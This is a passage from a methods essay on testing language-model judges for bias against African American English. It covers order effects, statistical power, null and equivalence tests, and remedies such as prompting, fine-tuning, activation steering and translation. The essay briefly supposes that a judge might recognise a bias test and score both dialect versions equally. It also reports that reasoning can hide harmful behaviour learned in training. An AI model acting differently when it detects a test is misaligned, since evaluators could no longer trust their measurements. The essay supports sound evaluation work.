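The second dialect could be Appalachian English, again written by its speakers. If it loses as many points as AAE, the judge probably penalizes nonstandard grammar in general. That would change the explanation, but AAE speakers would still lose the same number of points.

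The last control is to score the same text twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and uses it when checking whether further training has changed a model's behavior. The average difference between the two runs should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the text is affecting the scores, such as an update to the model between runs.

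The company should repeat the ratings for both dialects, because a judge's ratings can be less consistent for one of them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, DeepSeek-V3 rated intelligence over five runs, and its self-consistency was 0.71 for SAE tweets and 0.56 for AAE tweets.

### The wording and dialect of the prompt

Small changes in a prompt can shift a judge's scores, so the company should write roughly five versions of its instructions, some of them in AAE, and average the scores. Hofmann and colleagues used only standard English prompts, so their results don't show whether the models reacted to AAE itself or to the mismatch between the AAE text and the prompt.

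Some evidence suggests that the surrounding dialect matters. In one test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a model saw the start of a tweet and chose between an SAE and an AAE continuation. Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation 89 percent of the time after an SAE opening and 61 percent after an AAE one. Choosing how a tweet continues is a different task from scoring an answer, so the company would have to run its own comparison.

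If AAE answers do worse under both AAE and SAE instructions, the mismatch between the dialect of the instructions and that of the answers can't be the whole cause. The result with SAE instructions matters most for measuring harm, assuming the company writes its real prompts in SAE.

The test should also run both with the judge's reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even if three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides a dialect penalty in the same way, but operators often shorten or disable it to save money, so a judge that passes only with reasoning on could still cause harm.

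### Showing the judge both versions

The main test should give the judge one answer at a time, which keeps the pairing hidden, as in the human experiment. A prompt with both versions reveals the pairing, because the answers give the same advice and differ only in language. The judge might then exaggerate the difference, or it might recognize a test for bias and give both answers the same score. The company would not learn in either case how the judge treats an AAE answer that arrives by itself.

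A prompt that asks how lazy or stupid a tweet is looks like a test in either dialect, even if it shows only one text of the matched pair. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests gave much the same results as the others, but could not rule out that looking like a test had an effect.

If the company's judge normally picks the better of two answers, a side-by-side test is still worthwhile, as long as it runs every pair in both orders. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, reports that order influences judges most when the answers are similar in quality, and matched pairs are designed to be similar.

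The order of the answers can strongly affect a model's choice. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 908 cases. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker preference, with 68 cases for the second position and 38 for the first. If the AAE answer always came second, Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second position could make it look biased in favor of AAE.

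Suppose the SAE answer wins 40 percent of trials when it comes first and 80 percent when it comes second. The average is 60 percent, which indicates a moderate preference for SAE, and the gap between the two orders indicates a strong preference for the second position. If the company had tested only with the SAE answer first, it would have concluded that the judge preferred AAE.

The average should be reported with the share of pairs in which the same answer won in both orders. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs of answers, verdicts were inconsistent in 25 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B. A judge as inconsistent as Llama 3 8B shows little preference between the answers that a test could measure.

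### How certain is a gap of 0.30?

For each question, the company averages the scores of the two SAE versions and subtracts the average of the two AAE versions. Over 40 questions, the mean gap is 0.30 points and the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.9. The 95% interval is

$$0.30 \pm 2.02 \times \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.30 \pm 0.29$$

or about 0.01 to 0.59. (The multiplier is 1.96 for large samples and 2.02 for 40 pairs.) The gap is statistically significant, but it could be negligible or more than half a point.

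Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the company needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.9^2}{0.30^2} \approx 71$$

pairs. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With 40 pairs, the chance of detecting a gap of this size is only a little over one half. A small test also tends to exaggerate the gaps it does detect. Here any gap below 0.29 would fail to reach significance, so if companies publish only their significant results, the published gaps will be too large on average.

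The company should average the gaps from the five prompts for each question and then analyze the 40 averages. If it treated the 200 gaps as independent, it would calculate an interval of 0.17 to 0.43, which is far too narrow if the five prompts give similar scores. In one of Miller's examples, a mathematics test that translates each question into several languages, the correct margin of error was almost twice the naive one. If each writer contributed four answers, the analysis should also allow for similarities between answers by the same person.

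Repeating the scoring can reduce the number of pairs needed, but only to a limit. Suppose that 0.45 of the gaps' variance of 0.81 comes from real differences between questions and 0.36 from randomness in the judge's scores. Averaging five runs cuts the random part to 0.07, which reduces the number of pairs needed from 71 to 46. The company will still need about 40 pairs however many runs it averages.

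Miller advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the company uses the judge that way. At zero, the judge always gives its most likely score. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, because a probability just above one half becomes a certain yes. When a judge answers without reasoning and its probabilities are available, calculating its average score from them removes the randomness without this side effect.

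The company should also report the refusal rate for each dialect, since a refusal can disadvantage a writer too. When *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* had Llama-3.1-8B rate tweets separately, the model refused to rate 42 percent of the AAE tweets and 39 percent of the SAE ones.

### Subtracting the effect of typos

Suppose typos lower the SAE scores by 0.12 points. Subtracting this from 0.30 leaves 0.18 points that typos don't account for. This is the same as comparing the AAE answers directly with the SAE answers with typos, because the clean SAE scores cancel out.

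The remaining gap is harder to establish. If its standard deviation is also 0.9, the interval with 40 questions runs from −0.11 to 0.47, so the judge may treat AAE no worse than typos. Detecting a true difference of 0.18 with 80 percent probability would take about 197 questions. A test large enough to find a dialect gap can therefore be much too small to show that the gap is specific to dialect.

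Both numbers belong in the results because they measure different things. The 0.18 estimates how much AAE matters beyond the effect of visible irregularities. An AAE speaker who writes without typos still loses the full 0.30.

### Why an absolute gap is never zero

When score differences are averaged, a pair that favors SAE by one point cancels out a pair that favors AAE by one point. To avoid this, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* also reports the mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each difference. The paper treats even small values above zero as evidence of bias.

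But a fair judge with noisy scores would also have a mean absolute gap above zero. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, the mean absolute gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \text{standard deviation} \approx 0.80 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

If the score gaps between paired texts have a standard deviation of 0.9, a judge with no preference between the dialects would show a mean absolute gap of 0.72 points, and a judge with a true average gap of 0.30 would show 0.76. The mean absolute gap therefore hardly distinguishes between the two judges. Testing whether it is above zero can't help, because it equals zero only if every pair ties.

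Noise in the ratings probably inflates the published absolute gaps. In separate ratings, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest absolute gaps of the three models and was also the least consistent when it rated the same tweet again. Noise isn't the only influence, though, since GPT-4.0-mini was much less consistent than DeepSeek-V3 but had similar absolute gaps. The same paper's signed differences don't have this problem, and they still favor SAE.

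The null test provides the right comparison. If two runs on identical text differ by an average of 0.72 points and the SAE and AAE versions differ by 0.76, dialect adds very little to the variation between runs. If the two runs differ by only 0.2 points, the judge treats the two versions differently in many of the pairs, even if the differences cancel out on average.

### From a gap to a selection rate

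A gap of 0.30 points on a ten-point scale can put AAE speakers at a large disadvantage, depending on how the company uses the scores. Suppose that the scores of different SAE answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the company accepts answers scoring at least one standard deviation above the SAE mean. It then accepts 15.9 percent of the SAE answers. Shifting the same answers down by 0.3 points leaves 9.7 percent above the cutoff, so almost four in ten of the answers that would have passed in SAE fail in AAE.

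| Cutoff above the SAE mean | SAE accepted | AAE accepted | Share of acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50.0% | 38.2% | 24% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 9.7% | 39% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.1% | 53% |

The stricter the cutoff, the larger the share of acceptances that AAE speakers lose. The size of this loss is also uncertain. With a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean, the interval of 0.01 to 0.59 corresponds to AAE acceptance rates from 15.6 down to 5.6 percent.

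This calculation uses the standard deviation of the scores, not of the paired gaps. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 0.30-point gap would be a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations, and the AAE rate would be 12.5 percent. Converting a paired Cohen's d into a selection rate therefore requires knowing the spread of the scores. Real scores are also whole numbers that often bunch near the top of the scale, so the company should check the estimate by counting how many answers in each dialect pass its actual cutoff.

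### Rating the writer

An accuracy score might not reveal an opinion of the writer that would matter in another task. To check, the company can ask the judge to rate the writer on status and solidarity traits, and analyze the two sets of ratings separately. If AAE lowers the status ratings by 0.4 points and raises the solidarity ratings by 0.4, the two effects will cancel out in an overall favorability score.

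Kaplan's preliminary test covered seven aspects of a model's behavior. The overall score did not change, but two aspects clearly shifted. Because Kaplan chose those two after seeing the results, the main experiment tested them with newly written questions. A company that notices an unexpected gap in one trait should also retest that trait with newly written questions.

Questions about the writer's traits, such as intelligence, should come in separate prompts from the request for an accuracy score, so that the trait ratings don't influence that score. The order of the traits should also vary, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a prompt can affect a judge's scores.

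Testing more traits also produces more false alarms. Twelve traits and three judges make 36 tests, and with a 5 percent risk in each, about two would be significant by chance even if dialect had no effect. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison in a test, not only to those a researcher wants to report.

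Measuring the opposite of each trait as well adds less information than it seems to. In the ratings of tweets, politeness and rudeness were so strongly correlated that they were nearly the same measurement, while determination and laziness were only weakly related. Counting politeness and rudeness as two separate findings of bias would overstate the evidence.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose a second judge shows a mean gap of 0.05 points over 40 questions, again with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% interval is −0.24 to 0.34. The gap is not significant, but the company can't conclude that this judge is fair, because the interval includes the 0.30 that the first judge showed. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* points out that a result like this can mean that there is no difference or that the test was too small to find one.

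The company can instead test whether the gap is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the smallest effect of interest in advance and using two one-sided tests to reject effects at least that large in either direction. The company might choose 0.20 points, a gap that would lower the acceptance rate at its cutoff from 15.9 to 11.5 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, both tests reject effects of that size if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.20 and 0.20.

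| Questions | Mean gap | 90% interval | Gaps of 0.20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 | Not ruled out |
| 200 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Ruled out |

If the true gap is zero, the company needs about 174 questions for an 80 percent chance of ruling out gaps of 0.20 or more. If it can ask only 40, it can still report the interval, so readers can see how large a penalty the test could have missed.

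A null result also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the judge scored answers one at a time with its reasoning on, the result is weak evidence about how it would rank two answers with its reasoning off.

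## Attempts to reduce the effect

A remedy that shrinks the gap in scores between dialects must still leave the judge able to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A judge that gave every answer 5 out of 10 would show no gap, but it would be useless. The improvement should also extend to dialects that the developers didn't use to build the remedy. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the model's training, its internal activity and the text it receives, but few have checked either requirement.

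### Telling the model to ignore dialect

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to penalize dialect or informality. Jadhav and colleagues told their graders "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English", but both models still took points off casual essays. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried a similar instruction on Llama-3.1-8B, adding that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects. According to the main text, this reduced the gaps in side-by-side ratings and on several traits in separate ratings, but a chart caption describes small, mixed changes that didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings. The researchers say that the results depended on the prompt's wording and varied between runs.

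These findings are compatible, since an instruction can reduce a penalty without removing it. The instruction may also fail to address how the penalty arises. For example, a model could rate a casual essay as less clearly argued when only the style differs, and the instruction doesn't forbid this. Kharchenko and colleagues found that hedging lowered models' estimates of what job candidates knew, and they tried three debiasing methods. Some models improved a lot, while others stayed as biased or became more so.

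Ullasci and colleagues compared prompting with a multi-agent system, in which one model call writes an answer, a second criticizes it for unsupported or stereotyped inferences, and a third revises it. They used the 15 sentence pairs and eight tasks from their earlier comparison, such as choosing adjectives or a job for the writer. Another language model scored each output for bias from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score for AAE minus the average for SAE, so zero means the outputs for both dialects were scored as equally biased on average.

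| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Role of "unbiased linguistic analyst" | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Write, criticize, revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The multi-agent system had the smallest gap in all three models, but many of the differences are small enough to be chance. If the scoring model rated all 120 outputs per dialect and we treat them as independent, the margin of error on each gap is roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points. The improvement in Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably real, but Llama's increase from 1.19 to 1.47 could easily be chance.

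The reasoning prompt also told the model to check whether grammar or dialect had influenced its decision, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. With this prompt, Llama trusted 14 of the 15 SAE writers with an important task but only 2 of the 15 AAE writers. Claude Haiku 4.5 began refusing some of the tasks, such as choosing adjectives for a writer. Refusing may be right when a model is asked to guess a stranger's character from one sentence, but it isn't an option for a model that grades essays.

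Equal treatment in this experiment didn't always mean better judgment. With the role prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 distrusted more writers in both groups, 13 SAE and 14 AAE compared with 11 and 12 without it, while the gap stayed at one writer. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether any method preserved the model's ability to judge quality. It also compared SAE only with AAE.

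*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studied race and gender bias in hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Anti-bias prompts that had worked in simple tests failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups. This finding may not hold for dialect, but it is a reason for companies to test a fairness instruction inside the full prompt they plan to use.

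*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes a method for models that judge scientific ideas. A separate module identifies stylistic features of each proposal and adds guidance about them to the judge's prompt, without changing the judge itself. This guidance is more specific than a general instruction to be fair because it tells the judge what to discount in each text.

### Training a model to give equal scores

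In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the SAE and AAE versions of a tweet the same scores. The targets were the scores the model had given the SAE version when rating it separately. If the model had rated the SAE version 3 for intelligence and the AAE version 2, the target for both became 3. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

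When the model rated tweets separately, the effect sizes shrank for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, but grew for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. When it rated two tweets side by side, they shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The target scores came from separate ratings, which may be why the training helped less in side-by-side ratings.

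The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the successes, but its results section reports that their gaps grew. One possible reason is the sign of Cohen's d, which in this paper is usually positive for favorable traits and negative for unfavorable ones. A shrinking gap therefore lowers d for intelligence but raises it for laziness, so reading every rise as a deterioration gets half the traits wrong.

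A larger paired d also doesn't necessarily mean a larger penalty, because fine-tuning can raise d by making the gaps more consistent. Suppose training reduces the mean gap from 0.30 to 0.20 points and the standard deviation of the gaps from 0.90 to 0.40. The penalty falls by a third, but d rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The raw gaps before and after training would show whether this happened.

Refusals also make the ratings from before and after fine-tuning harder to compare. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to rate about 40 percent of the tweets separately. Afterward, it refused 5.46 percent of the AAE prompts and 2.85 percent of the SAE prompts. The two sets of averages therefore cover different tweets, and a fair comparison would use only the tweets that the model rated both times.

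Using SAE scores as the target is also debatable. The researchers chose them because they were less negative, and acknowledge that this makes one dialect the reference point. They also warn that equal scores may be superficial and leave the source of the bias in place. For some traits, equal scores may even be wrong. If a translator made a tweet more formal, a reader could reasonably rate the two versions differently for sophistication, but the training would teach the model to ignore that difference.

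The experiment trained and tested the model on AAE and SAE tweets from one collection. It therefore doesn't show whether the training would help speakers of Appalachian English, or whether the model can still distinguish a thoughtful tweet from a foolish one.

Research on second-language writers has paid more attention to accuracy. Automated systems give strong English learners low scores, which *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) attributes to a shortage of such students in the training data. The paper uses a language model to create more examples. On a California science test, this reduced the bias against high-scoring learners and kept overall scoring performance steady. It worked about as well as adding real students' answers.

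*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan, 2026) reports a 39.9 percent reduction in bias against proficient second-language writers, along with better overall accuracy. Its scorers are based on DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which are much older than today's LLM judges. Still, the results suggest that reducing a language penalty doesn't have to make a scorer less accurate, at least when there are reference scores to train on.

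### Preference training with AAE examples

Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback reduced covert dialect prejudice. Barnhart and colleagues found that ordinary preference training left the pattern of associations in Llama 3 8B almost unchanged, and they also tried training on African American English (AAE).

GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 74,806 examples from a preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness into African American English (AAE). One copy of the model was then trained on the translations alone and another on an even mix of translations and originals. The first copy's trait scores moved toward AAE by an average of 0.157 and the second's by 0.106, each with a standard deviation of 0.020. As in the ordinary training, all the traits moved by similar amounts, so the contrast between "brilliant" and "lazy" hardly changed.

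This isn't surprising, because the model learns from a pair of AAE answers which one people prefer, but not how an AAE speaker compares with an SAE speaker. Training for longer, using other preference datasets and starting from a Mistral model also left the pattern largely intact. The researchers used LoRA throughout, so training all the parameters might have had a larger effect.

Training a chatbot on the scores of current reward models is unlikely to teach it to treat dialects equally. All ten reward models that Yang tested favored questions in Standard American English on some kinds of problem and questions in African American English on others.

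### Shifting a model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used steering to make six open models less likely to switch to Standard American English when continuing text written in African American English.

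The method starts by finding a direction that separates the dialects. The researchers ran 7,000 AAE and SAE pairs through a model. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. For a layer with only two numbers, an average difference of (3, 4) has length 5, so the direction would be (0.6, 0.8).

They then looked for the layers that matter most. They added random noise to the AAE features in a sentence, restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration moved the model toward an AAE continuation. They steered the four layers with the largest effects, changing the activations *h* at layer *l* to

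$$h'_l = h_l + \beta w_l \hat{v}_l$$

where $\hat{v}_l$ is the dialect direction, $w_l$ gives more weight to layers with larger effects, and β sets the overall strength. With a combined strength of 0.5, the two-number example would add (0.3, 0.4) to the activations of every token.

On 2,000 new pairs, the models chose between an AAE and an SAE continuation of an AAE opening and labeled the sentiment of both versions of each post. The table compares the original models with the steered ones and, for the continuation task, with versions fine-tuned using LoRA.

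| Model | AAE continuation chosen: original | LoRA | Steered | Same sentiment label: original | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 74% | 86% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 73% | 77% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 80% | 85% |
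| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 51% | 65% |

Steering also worked better than prompting on these measures. It had little effect on the models' choices after SAE openings and changed accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5 percentage points. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered one the better dialect match 73.0 percent of the time and the original 9.8 percent. They also flagged fewer of the steered continuations as exaggerated (5.1 against 35.2 percent).

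This is the most thoroughly tested remedy for the effect of AAE, but the tests mainly measure which wording a model prefers. The models never rated a person's intelligence or graded an answer. Labeling sentiment is closer to judging, and agreement between the labels improved in every model. But agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model that called every post neutral would score 100 percent on agreement.

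Steering toward African American English (AAE) could be the wrong approach for a model that judges text. It shifts the model's activations toward those that AAE text produces, which makes sense when the model has to continue a text in AAE. But if those activations also encode a stereotype about the writer, the shift might lower the ratings of people who write in Standard American English without helping anyone else.

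A judge probably needs the dialect difference removed instead. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* did this for race and gender by finding the associated directions in the model's activations and neutralizing them while the model ran. Bias in hiring decisions usually fell below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent, and the model largely maintained its performance. The directions came from a simple synthetic dataset but still worked in the realistic hiring prompts, which is a harder test of generalization than the anti-bias prompts passed.

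Dialect should be easy to locate in the same way, since a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from the activations at least 99 percent of the time in all nine models that Yang examined. Removing it safely may be harder than removing race or gender, because dialect grammar carries meaning. An edit that also blurred the difference in meaning between "she be late" and "she late" would make the model's judgments more equal across dialects but its interpretation of that dialect less accurate.

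### Rewriting the text before judging it

A company could also translate every answer into Standard American English before the judge sees it. This requires no access to the judge's parameters and would work with any commercial model. In matched pairs, Standard American English translations of tweets in African American English usually get better ratings than the originals, so translation can raise scores, but these comparisons don't show whether the new scores are more accurate.

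Translating answers into Standard American English (SAE) before judging them may change what the writer said. Outright failures are rare. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemini 3 Flash failed to return a usable translation for only 16 of 17,495 tweets. Subtle errors, such as turning habitual *be* into *is*, are more worrying. A translator might also repair a weak argument while fixing its grammar, and the judge would then be scoring the translator's work as well as the writer's. For that reason, anyone using this method should also rewrite the SAE answers and check that bad answers still score badly afterward.

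Searches found no experiment that tests whether rewriting texts in a standard form reduces a judge's dialect gap. The closest is *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studied models grading students' mathematics. It took 72 solutions on which the judge's score had been off by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge was still off by that much on 64 of them (88.9 percent), so it evidently had trouble with the students' reasoning. But the study selected solutions for large scoring errors, whatever the cause, so it provides little evidence about texts that a judge marks down because of their style.

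Rewriting has also had limited success when the model must solve a problem. Lin and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, found that significant gaps in performance remained when the prompt told the model to translate an AAE question into SAE.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects to translation in principle, arguing that it erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it, and cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. The objection is strongest when a system returns the altered text to the writer or publishes it. A temporary copy that only the judge reads doesn't change the writer's own text, and an applicant might well prefer it to a lower score. But translation doesn't change the judge either, and an untranslated AAE answer would still lose points.
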